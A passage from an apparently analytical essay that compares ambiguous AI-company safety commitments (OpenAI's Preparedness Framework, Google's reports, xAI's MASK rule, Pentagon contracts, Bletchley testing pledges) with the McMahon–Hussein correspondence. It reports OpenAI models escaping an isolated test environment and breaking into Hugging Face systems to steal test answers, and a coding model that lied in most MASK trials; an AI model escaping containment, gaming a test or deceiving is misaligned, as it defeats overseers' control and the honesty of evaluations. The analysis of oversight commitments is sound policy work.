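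This would be a narrow disagreement if OpenAI could tell whether a model has B, long-range autonomy. But OpenAI conceded in the system card that it had no robust tests or thresholds for this and relied on proxies, which test something related that is easier to measure. Its example was TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. OpenAI's reading therefore needs a rule for when the tests are inconclusive. The company might owe safeguards only if it finds autonomy, or unless it can rule autonomy out.

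| What the tests establish | A requires S | A and B require S, and OpenAI must find B | A and B require S, and OpenAI must rule B out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| The model lacks it | Required, but evidence of the lack can meet the standard | Not required | Not required |
| The tests cannot tell | Safeguards required | Not required | Safeguards required |

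If good tests show that a model lacks autonomy, the two readings have nearly the same result, because under the appendix that evidence can itself satisfy the misalignment standard. The readings differ in practice when the tests are inconclusive, as they probably were for GPT-5.3-Codex. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests and that internal experts had confirmed this. But a model may have an ability that it did not demonstrate, and OpenAI wrote in its framework that it regards any single round of capability testing as a lower bound.

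The proxy is also hard to interpret. The model scored 77.3% on the second version of TerminalBench, up from its predecessor's 64%, according to figures Mowshowitz collected. Because the proxy has no threshold, neither score shows whether the model has long-range autonomy, and no score could have triggered the duty.

Other results in the system card are mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, against 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". Testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still finding new results after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the challenges in the security firm Irregular's test of whether a model can plan and carry out an attack in several stages.

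OpenAI had been more cautious about cybersecurity. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in that capability, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out. Mowshowitz praised that decision and argued that the same rule should apply to autonomy. If it does, OpenAI was obliged to apply the safeguards even on its own reading of the table. OpenAI could reply that the framework contains no such general rule, and that a company which assumed every poorly measured capability was present would have to apply every safeguard to every model. That reply would be more persuasive if the two capabilities were less alike. One way to be High in cybersecurity is to automate whole operations against defended targets, which is close to the framework's definition of long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had written that it could not rule out this kind of automation.

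The existing safeguards would not have settled the matter. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of its coding models for five months, but the monitoring took place after the event. The company acknowledged that this was not adequate protection for a formal report on internal deployment risks.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Nolan wrote about the dispute again five months later in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), which mentions no enforcement action.

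By then the facts about autonomy had changed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were. If he is right about the autonomy, the ambiguity doesn't matter for these models, because both readings require the safeguards.

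The borders of the vilayet of Syria were known throughout the "districts" dispute, so the answer about Palestine under any one reading of McMahon's phrase never changed. OpenAI's reading, however, can give a different answer with each new model or improvement in the tests.

### What counts as a new release

Google and its critics disagreed about when its promise to publish safety reports applied. In the 2023 White House commitments, Google had promised to publish a safety report for each significant new public release of a model. In March 2025 it made Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, available to the public as "experimental" without publishing one. Google said the report would follow when the model left the experimental stage, and it published one in April. Critics objected that the public was already using the model.

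"Public release" is ambiguous, much as "districts" is. It can mean the day outsiders can first use a model, or the formal launch of a finished product. The first meaning suits the purpose of a safety report better, because people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. The choice of meaning mattered less than it did for Palestine, because it affected only when Google had to publish the report, not whether it had to. But Google also decided which models to call experimental, while Britain could not redraw the old Ottoman provinces to suit its interpretation of the letter.

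In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons for longer before it answers. This raised the related question of whether the update required a new evaluation under Google's safety framework, which calls for one when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, Gallagher reports that the updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project had asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations.

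A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after the update, the company released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. The inference is plausible but unproven. The comparison of scores overstates the change in the underlying model, because the longer reasoning accounts for some of the gain.

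A rise from 31% to 85% is clearly material, even though "material" is a vague word. In its first answer, Google avoided the word by treating the update as a new way of running an old model. But the framework, at least as Gallagher quotes it, refers to updates in general, which would seem to include a new mode.

Even a commitment with an exact threshold can be disputed in this way. In August 2025 xAI, the company behind the Grok models, published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. According to Gallagher, xAI said the rule did not cover a model designed for coding. xAI was relying on an exception it had not written down, not on any ambiguity or vagueness in the threshold. Britain did the same when it argued that any informed reader would have known Palestine was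 special. Britain's argument was better, because Palestine's religious importance was at least obvious to both sides.

### Astra and the promise to halt development

OpenAI's framework contains a stronger promise for the Critical level. In the cybersecurity row, the company promised to "halt further development" until it had "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

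Outside readers argued about this threshold before Astra was an issue. After the Hugging Face break-in, Calvin told Nolan that the unreleased model very much appeared to have met the criteria. Johnston thought a plain reading led to the same conclusion but conceded that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI might say that the model also had to exploit the most serious kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the break-in did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the level.

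On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model that had played no part in the break-in. It said it had assessed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. It was introducing stricter security controls and pausing internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet them.

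OpenAI described a broader slowdown on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads also remained paused, but some training and testing that met the new requirements continued.

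OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It attributed the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in, so the pause is weak evidence that OpenAI was carrying out the Critical clause. The company released the model on 3 September, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

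Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends partly on what "halt further development" covers. The natural meaning is that all development of the model stops, and OpenAI stopped only some of it. But the duty to halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate standards, and specifying a standard requires less than implementing it. On the most literal reading, the company could have resumed work on the day it wrote down the new requirements, which would make the promise nearly worthless. But OpenAI kept many activities on hold until they met the new controls.

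It is also unclear when the duty to halt Astra began. In February, OpenAI had applied the High safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex because it could not rule out the High level. By the same rule, the duty began on 7 August, and some development continued over the next 25 days. If the duty began only with the formal finding of 1 September, OpenAI by then had safeguards that it considered sufficient, so it never had to halt. A company that makes the finding itself could always delay the finding until it is ready. Nothing in the record shows that OpenAI did this on purpose, and it published its first doubts about Astra the day after its staff formed them.

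OpenAI also applied its threshold fairly strictly. Its main published evidence was that Astra had built working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and had found two previously unknown flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in a browser. A company that wanted to avoid its commitment could have argued that these were not yet "many" systems.

The framework's largest gap is that OpenAI described its High safeguards in detail in 2025 but never described a Critical standard, so outsiders had nothing to compare the new controls with. OpenAI also wrote that year that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the rewriting was under way by mid-August. But on 28 September, weeks after the release, OpenAI wrote in *Towards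 safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that it was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices.

The standard for release, "sufficiently minimize", was also vague. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI cited test results to support its judgment that Astra met this standard. In tests that used tricks to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. These are large improvements, but they cannot show that the remaining risk is small enough, because OpenAI had not said in advance what result would be sufficient.

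Commentators who follow AI safety disagreed about how much OpenAI gave up by pausing. Some suspected that it gave up very little, because insecure training environments were already damaging its models and it had to repair them for commercial reasons. Others thought that stopping a major training run was a real sacrifice and wanted competitors to do the same.

The Astra case resembles McMahon's silence about Palestine more than his use of "districts". In both, the drafter left out something the promise later depended on. But McMahon gave Hussein no sign that Palestine was an open question, while OpenAI had told its readers a year earlier that the framework would need an update before a model reached the Critical level. OpenAI could also fill the gap on its own, and did so while deciding whether to release the model.

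## Exceptions whose extent one side controls

By 1939 Britain relied less on the four towns than on the other limit in McMahon's October letter, which confined his assurances to land where Britain was "free to act without detriment to the interests of her ally, France". In the English text, reprinted as *The McMahon Letter*, this condition comes before the numbered assurances, so all of them depended on it. The British representatives called the wording "perfectly clear", according to the Colonial Office report, but nobody could draw the limit on a map without knowing what France wanted in Syria and how much of that Britain would accept.

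### What McMahon and Hussein knew

The idea for this exception came partly from al-Faruqi, who thought the Arabs might accept a general reservation for areas where Britain had to consider its allies. On 18 October 1915 McMahon suggested wording to London that protected the interests of Britain's "present Allies", which included Russia. Six days later he named only France, which narrowed the exception but did not specify the areas it covered.

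The historian Shambrook (2015) writes that McMahon excluded land in deference to French interests as he understood them at the time. But on 26 October McMahon told the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, "I am not aware of the extent of French claims in Syria". He also did not know how far the British government had agreed to recognise them. He explained that he had treated the four towns as Arab, and had added the general condition in case France claimed them too.

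McMahon was using the condition to cover his ignorance of how much France would demand. This was prudent for an official in Cairo, who could hardly commit Britain against its main ally in the middle of a war, but it made Hussein's claim even to Damascus depend on that unknown demand. McMahon's explanation of the condition also mentions only the towns, so it does little to support the later argument that the condition was meant to exclude Palestine.

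The British representatives argued in 1939 that Hussein must have known about the French claims, if only from Arab nationalists in Syria. He probably did. In December 1912 the French prime minister had even made public a British declaration that largely recognised them. But the British side also described the claims as covering "wide and to some extent undefined areas", and Hussein could not look up the border of an undefined area. He could know that there was an exception without knowing how much land it removed. (The Arabic translation he received also garbled the condition.)

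### Britain and France draw the line

On 21 October, three days before McMahon's letter, Grey met the French ambassador, Paul Cambon, and suggested that France appoint someone to discuss the future borders of Syria. Britain was arranging to negotiate the extent of the exception with France before Hussein had received the letter.

At the first meeting in London, on 23 November, the diplomat François Georges-Picot claimed for France everything from the Taurus Mountains to the Egyptian frontier, and inland as far as Mosul. Two days earlier Sir Mark Sykes, who soon took over the negotiations for Britain, had sent a telegram from Cairo through McMahon. In the telegram, preserved in *File 53/1915 Pt 2 German War* (1915), Sykes wrote that Britain's task was to "get Arabs to concede as much as possible to French" and to obtain a British outlet at Haifa.

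McMahon's letter of 14 December, which put off the question of Aleppo and Beirut, came between the first and second meetings with Picot. At the second, on 21 December, Picot said France would accept Arab administration in Damascus, Homs, Hama and Aleppo. He and Sykes then met almost daily and initialled a joint memorandum on 3 January 1916, two days after Hussein's letter refusing France any land in the region.

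The Sykes–Picot Agreement gave France direct control of the Syrian coast and of Cilicia to its north. The four inland towns would go to an Arab state or confederation, in a zone of French influence. Britain would get southern Iraq, a zone of influence between there and Palestine, and the ports of Haifa and Acre. Most of Palestine was to have an international administration, whose form the Allies would settle after consulting Russia and representatives of the Sharif.

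Once Russia had agreed, Britain and France exchanged formal letters. Grey's letter, dated 16 May 1916 and marked secret, is in *Miscellaneous correspondence, reports, maps and other papers concerning the Middle East* (1916). He acknowledged that France accepted the limits of the Arab state and of "those parts of Syria where French interests predominate". McMahon's exception covered very close to the same subject, so it now had something like a definition, though Hussein did not have a copy. McMahon had learned the terms at the end of April, and he and Grey agreed to keep them from the Arabs.

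How much Hussein learned afterwards is uncertain. Sykes and Picot visited him in May 1917 to discuss the agreement, but people who were present later doubted that the two men had really explained it. The Bolsheviks published the full text that November. The Arab delegates said in 1939 that Hussein had discovered the agreement by accident, and that when he protested, Britain tried to convince him it did not exist.

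Only Britain knew what it had told both France and Hussein. France found out in December 1915 that Britain was writing to Hussein, but not that Britain had made him formal commitments.

Lord Maugham defended the agreement by pointing out that Sykes had persuaded France to give up direct control of inland Syria, which was very difficult, and that the clause on Palestine provided for consulting Hussein. His point about inland Syria is fair, because Britain did bargain the exception down from Picot's opening claim. But Britain was also bargaining for Haifa and Iraq in the same negotiations, so it had reasons to give France more than Hussein would have, and Hussein was not there to object.

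### Whether the exception ended when France's claim did

France gave up its claim to Palestine in Britain's favour shortly after the war. The Arab delegates argued that the exception then no longer covered Palestine, because its only justification had been Britain's duty to an ally. Once France no longer wanted the land, they said, Britain was free to act, and Palestine was again part of the area promised to Hussein.

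The British answered that the exception was fixed on 24 October 1915, so McMahon had promised nothing about land where Britain was not free to act on that day, and nothing France did later could enlarge the promise. They also argued that France had not given up Palestine completely, since as a member of the League of Nations it still had a voice in the country's future. This second argument is weak, because other League members also had a voice and McMahon had made no exception for them.

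The grammar slightly favours Britain, because McMahon used the present tense when he wrote of land where Britain "is free to act". Fixing the exception's extent at the date of the letter would also have protected Hussein if France had asked for more in 1916. The purpose of the exception favours the Arab side, because McMahon had presented it as a concession to France, and after France withdrew, Britain used it to keep Palestine for itself.

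A bigger problem for the British reading is that there was no agreed extent to fix on 24 October 1915, only French claims. Lord Maugham measured the exception by those claims, which he described as running down the coast to Egypt and inland to Damascus, and elsewhere he added Aleppo. But if the exception covered everything France claimed, it also covered Damascus and Aleppo, the towns McMahon had just used to mark the edge of the Arab area, and he had no need to exclude the land to their west separately. Britain never applied its reading this way. McMahon may have intended the exception that broadly, judging by his dispatch of 26 October, but if so, he had promised Hussein almost nothing definite in western Syria.

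The Arab delegates also argued that Britain had never meant to reserve Palestine for France, because it was trying to keep France out. The de Bunsen committee had written in June 1915 that it felt free to assume "that the French claim will be rejected". George Antonius, the delegations' secretary-general, described McMahon's letter as the first of several steps towards keeping France out. Lord Maugham accepted that Britain wanted to limit the French claim, but replied that there was no evidence of such a scheme and that France would have ignored a promise Britain made to someone else. He was probably right, since Britain could hope that the French claim would fail and still have to respect it in the meantime.

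Some British officials doubted their government's case. George Rendel, head of the Foreign Office's Eastern Department, wrote privately in 1937 that excluding Palestine stretched the text "almost to breaking point". He called the arrangements with France "extremely shadowy" and noted that they had soon ceased to operate.

### Four questions about an exception

Hussein's difficulty suggests four questions to ask of any exception: what it refers to, who controls that thing, whether the recipient can see it, and at what date the parties measure it. McMahon's exception referred to French "interests", which could mean whatever France claimed or only what Britain had recognised. France controlled its claims, and Britain helped decide which of them would count. Hussein could not see what those interests were. McMahon specified no date for measuring them, so the parties were still arguing about the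 date 23 years later.

AI companies' commitments contain exceptions of the same kind. Where the White House pledges of July 2023 mentioned particular models, they covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. When eight more companies joined in September, their version compared a new model with the company's own most advanced one. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, promises outside testing "where appropriate", as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 allows the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection.

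| Exception | What it refers to | Who controls that | Can outsiders see it? | Date of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House pledges, July 2023 | The strongest models in the industry | All the leading developers | Largely, if only released models count | Unclear |
| White House pledges, September 2023 | The company's own strongest model | The company | Only if the company has disclosed it | Probably when a new model appears |
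| Paris Call | Whether testing is "appropriate" | In practice, probably each signatory | Only if the signatory explains itself | Not specified |
| OpenAI's competitor clause | A competitor's model and safeguards | The competitor, though OpenAI assesses them | In part | When OpenAI confirms the facts |

How much the July pledges cover depends heavily on the date "current" refers to. If it means July 2023, they cover almost every major model since then, because those models are stronger than GPT-4 was. If the frontier moves, they don't cover a model from a company slightly behind the leader, even though that model may be nearly as dangerous. The list of examples suggests 2023, but the limit was presumably meant to spare companies from testing every minor model, which fits a moving frontier better. The word "overall" also excludes a model that is weak in general but very capable in a dangerous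 area, such as biology.

The September version is easier for a company to apply, but it gives the company control of the comparison. Suppose a company builds a strong model for internal use only, then releases a somewhat weaker one. The released model falls outside the pledge, even if it is the most capable model the public has ever used, because the company has already produced a stronger one. No signatory is known to have used the wording this way.

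The exception "where appropriate" depends on a company's judgment unless the signatories agree on a criterion for it, whereas the French claims existed whatever McMahon thought of them, and a historian can now look them up. Some flexibility makes sense, since a small model with no dangerous abilities may not need outside testing. But a company that declines to have a powerful model tested can say it judged testing inappropriate, and a critic would have trouble showing that it broke its word.

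The competitor clause is the best drafted of these exceptions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the competitor has released or developed such a model, and judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to show that they are stronger. Anthropic's 2024 policy, since revised, had a similar exception, under which the company would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

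The argument for such clauses is that if a dangerous system is already available without safeguards, one company can do little by keeping safeguards on its own model. That is sometimes true, but it depends on facts about the competitor that outsiders may be unable to check, because companies keep many of their security measures confidential. If several companies have the same clause, one company's relaxation could also give another a reason to relax. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor slows this process, but how far safeguards can fall still depends on the least careful developer. The 2025 framework has conditions for lowering safeguards but none for restoring them if the competitor later improves, so it is unclear whether the exception would lapse, as it was with the French exception.

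### The Pentagon and "all lawful" uses

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense and Anthropic disagreed over whether the law was a sufficient limit on what the military could do with an AI model. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered in January that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose model Claude the military was already using on classified networks, accepted most military uses but insisted on two exceptions, for mass surveillance of people in the United States and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision.

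The department said that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operated without human involvement. A spokesman noted that such surveillance was already illegal. On this reading, the word "lawful" already ruled out the worst cases, and Anthropic was asking for a veto over military decisions that belonged to the government.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 26 February that the law allowed more surveillance than the department implied. Government agencies can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations from commercial sources without a warrant, and AI can combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life. He thought the law had not caught up with this. Anthropic also complained that the department's final draft included the two limits alongside legal language that would let the department disregard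 them at will. On weapons, the company objected that AI was not yet reliable enough.

The two sides could agree about what the law currently said and still disagree about the contract, because the department wanted a limit that would change with the law and Anthropic wanted a fixed one.

The department also had a serious objection to Anthropic's wording. The term "mass surveillance" is vague, and officers may disagree about when a weapon is fully autonomous. If Anthropic interpreted these terms, the military would depend on an exception whose extent the company controlled, and might not learn how the company read it until an operation was under way. That would put the department in something like Hussein's position. A contract could reduce the problem by defining the terms and naming someone to settle disputes, but the two sides did not reach that stage. Hegseth announced on 27 February that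 he would designate Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department the same night and published part of the contract the next day. The department could use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". The company said it had still kept its limits on mass domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. It based this claim partly on practical safeguards, since it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety systems and keep its security-cleared staff involved, and partly on the laws and policies that the contract cited.

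These laws and policies differ in who can change them. The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, is very hard to amend, although courts can reinterpret it. Congress can rewrite the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The president can replace Executive Order 12333, which governs much intelligence collection, without Congress's approval. The department itself can revise Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

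The weapons clause depends heavily on that directive. The clause bars the department from using the models to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". But the directive calls only for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and does not require a person to approve every attack. The clause therefore does not restrict any use for which neither department policy nor another rule requires human control.

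Critics worried that the government would change the rules. OpenAI replied that the contract referred to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed, so a later change could not weaken the limits. Lord Maugham had also argued for a fixed date, but he did so to keep an exception wide. Here a fixed date would protect OpenAI and the public. The published text best supports OpenAI's reading for the weapons directive, which the text cites by its date, 25 January 2023. The reading is less convincing for "applicable law", which normally means whatever law applies when someone acts.

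The interpretation of a law can also change while its text stays the same. After 2006 the US government collected records of most Americans' phone calls under a law that let it demand things "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. It had persuaded a secret court that nearly all call records were relevant. The public could read the statute throughout but learned of this interpretation only from a leak in 2013. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the statute did not authorise the programme. For years, everyone with the power to stop the collection had considered it lawful. Laws are much more visible than the French claims were in 1915, but a government's interpretation of them can be just as hidden.

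Many people criticised OpenAI's contract on these grounds, and on 2 March the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced additional wording under which the models "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The department also stated that it understood this to prohibit deliberate tracking or monitoring with commercially bought personal data. Its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a further change to the contract before they could use the service.

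This was an improvement because it covered the example Amodei had given. The new ban still opens with "consistent with applicable laws", which could mean that it prohibits only surveillance that is already illegal. The sentence about purchased data counts against that reading, since agencies can often buy such data legally and a ban on only illegal surveillance would have little reason to mention it. "Intentionally" and "deliberate" leave more room for argument. An analyst who searches a large data set for foreigners will also find Americans in it, and the department's lawyers will normally be the first to decide whether that was deliberate. OpenAI can object or try to end the contract only if it learns what happened.

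### The court rulings

Hegseth used two different laws to designate Anthropic a risk, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with Anthropic. The department could still drop Claude and choose another supplier, as the newsletter Popular AI (2026) explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

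The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to treat Anthropic as a risk after the company refused to allow the two uses. Judge Gregory Katsas warned of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

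These rulings concern how the government may treat a company that refuses its terms. Neither determines which kinds of surveillance or which weapons are lawful, so they do not settle what OpenAI's contract permits. But the September ruling affects the bargaining, because a company that wants a stricter limit than the law sets must now consider that the department may blacklist it for asking, and that at least one court has accepted this. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked for a rehearing, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

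Anthropic filed that petition to the full appeals court on 13 October, and the court had not ruled on it by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the judges to take the case because the court has reversed earlier rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

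## Promises without a single agreed text

The French condition had a further defect, because Hussein received it in translation. McMahon's office drafted its letters in English and sent them to Mecca in Arabic. Hussein replied in Arabic, and British officials worked from English translations. The two sides never agreed to treat one version as the authoritative text. Parties who hold different versions of a promise can disagree about what it says as well as what it means. The problem is worse if one of them has only someone else's account of the promise.

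### The English draft and the Arabic letter

The translator in Cairo was an agent called Ruhi, whose superior, Ronald Storrs, later described him as a fair but not a profound scholar of Arabic. Young had interpreted "districts" as provinces because it was translated as *wilaya*. In December 1920, within weeks of Young's memorandum, officials in London compared the English and Arabic versions and found that the Arabic had lost the limiting sense of the French exception, which hurt Britain's case.

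In the English text, McMahon gave his assurances for regions "wherein Great Britain is free to act" without harming French interests, which implies that it was not free to act in others. The Arabic sentence seemed to describe Britain as free to act in the whole area. A comma can make the same difference in English, where "the shops that are open" refers to some of the shops and "the shops, which are open" refers to all of them.

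On this point, the letter Hussein received promised him more than the letter McMahon drafted, and Britain relied on this point most in 1939. In Britain's defence, McMahon wrote in December 1915 that French interests were involved in Aleppo and Beirut, and Hussein's angry answer about France shows that he soon understood there was some kind of French reservation. But that exchange was about two northern vilayets and gave him no reason to think the French condition also excluded Jerusalem.

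The Arab delegates of 1939 seem to have given little weight to the mistranslation. In the Colonial Office report's summary of their case, they argued that the condition did not extend to Palestine and had lapsed in any case, taking for granted that there was a condition. They had the Arabic text and could have objected, so perhaps they still read the sentence as limiting, or thought their other arguments were stronger.

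A footnote in the same report records a smaller difference. Where the English had "Syria", the Arabic had *Bilad al-Sham*, a traditional name for the whole region, including Palestine. This slightly helps Britain's case, because Hussein could hardly have taken that name to mean only the north, but the rest of the phrase still excluded only the portions west of the four districts.

### Sixteen years of unofficial versions

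When Churchill cited the "District of Damascus" in 1922 and left out the other three towns, most British readers could not check him because they had no copy of the letter. In January 1923 the journalist J. M. N. Jeffries published excerpts in the *Daily Mail*, and copies circulated in the Arab press. A royal commission on Palestine printed more excerpts in 1937, and George Antonius published the whole correspondence in *The Arab Awakening* in 1938. The British government did not publish an official text until 3 March 1939, so for sixteen years people argued from unofficial versions that the government could not be held to and could not easily correct.

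Even then, publication was late. The prime minister had promised the letters to the House of Commons in February, but the Arab delegates to the Palestine conference found mistakes in the English, and the government held them back. On 1 March, James Maxton, a left-wing MP, complained that foreign delegates had copies but members of the House did not. R. A. Butler, answering for the government, said it wanted "the most correct texts" (Hansard, 1939).

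Clement Attlee, the leader of the opposition, asked for both the text on which Britain had based its policy for years and the corrected one. Butler replied that "the original action was taken upon Arabic texts". Sir Archibald Sinclair, the Liberal leader, then asked whether Butler was trying to persuade the House that the Cabinet had acted on documents in Arabic.

Sinclair's question was a good one, because Hussein's letters were originally in Arabic and McMahon's were first written in English. Officials in London had worked in English, while Hussein acted on the Arabic. Correcting the English to match the Arabic therefore gave a better record of what Britain had told Hussein but a worse record of what British officials believed they had offered him, so Attlee was right to want both.

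Two days later he got most of what he had asked for, because the official version indicated the changes. Antonius had proposed them, and J. Heyworth-Dunne, a lecturer in Arabic who advised the British side, had accepted them. According to the Colonial Office report, the Arab members still did not think the English was the best possible translation, but they agreed that it had no actual errors on any point essential to the dispute. This version, produced 23 years after the last letter, was the closest the letters came to an authoritative text. It settled very little, since the committee reported a fortnight later that its members could not agree on what the words meant.

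The committee also considered a promise that Britain had made orally. In January 1918 Commander D. G. Hogarth of the Arab Bureau brought Hussein a message about Jewish settlement in Palestine. The Arab delegates relied on notes that Hussein had made in Arabic during the conversation. According to these notes, Britain would allow settlement only as far as it was consistent with the political and economic freedom of the Arab population. The British government responded by publishing the message it had instructed Hogarth to deliver and his report on the visit. Neither side had approved the other's record of the conversation.

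### The access promise at Bletchley Park

AI companies' early promises of pre-deployment access, which lets an outside body test a model before its release, are more like Hogarth's message than McMahon's letters. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. This was Sunak's account of what the companies had promised, and it was loosely worded, since "priority access" could mean getting access before others but still after release.

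The larger claim came at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. On the second day, a group of governments and leading AI companies discussed safety testing. The British government published the outcome as a chair's statement, which is the host's own summary, not a contract that companies sign. The statement gave governments and companies a shared role in testing new models before and after release, but it did not commit any named company to submit its future models to Britain's new AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Sunak told the press that the parties had reached a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release, and many people took this to mean the companies had promised the institute access.

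In April 2024 *Politico* reported that most of them had not provided it. Four people close to the matter said OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without letting the institute test them. Anthropic had released its latest models in March, also without such a test. Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, said companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement", and said his company was working with the British institute on how it might be done. In the remarks *Politico* quoted, neither man said whether his company had made a promise.

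Some observers accused the companies of breaking a promise, and others asked for evidence that they had made one. Nobody could settle the argument, because it was unclear both what the companies had promised and what they had done. Sunak had an obvious interest in claiming success, and the published statement was weaker than his description of it, but a company could still have promised his officials more in private. One commentator reported hearing privately, from people at the institute and at one of the companies, that the *Politico* article was wrong and that Google DeepMind was not the only company sharing unreleased models. The sources could not say more because information about such models is secret.

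According to the published text, no company made a promise to the institute at Bletchley, so no company broke a promise made there. The companies still bear some blame, because they must have known what people believed and could have corrected it. But they may still have been negotiating the terms, and publicly contradicting a prime minister would have made that harder.

Access did become more common. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that it had worked with the British and American institutes and several private testers, and that assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints (versions saved partway through development) as well as the final launch candidates. But the question of what each company owes the British institute arose again in September 2026, when Anthropic declined to give the institute its latest model, as Ruberry (2026)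 reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. Some people in Britain feared that only Washington would review the most advanced models.

Three months later an MP asked the Foreign Office about Anthropic. In the reply, published as UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the minister Chris Elmore wrote that the institute had strong relationships with Anthropic and other developers, and that it was still testing "the world's most capable models" before release. This is compatible with Ruberry's report, because Elmore did not write that the institute tests all such models or that it had tested the one in question. Readers cannot tell from his answer whether Anthropic now gives Britain access before release, and observers in 2024 were in roughly the same position.

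### METR's access to Anthropic

The arrangements of late 2026 are much better documented. They began in September, when Amodei wrote that each leading AI company should give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this immediately. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes the pledge and rejects the idea behind it, arguing that METR is too small and has too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

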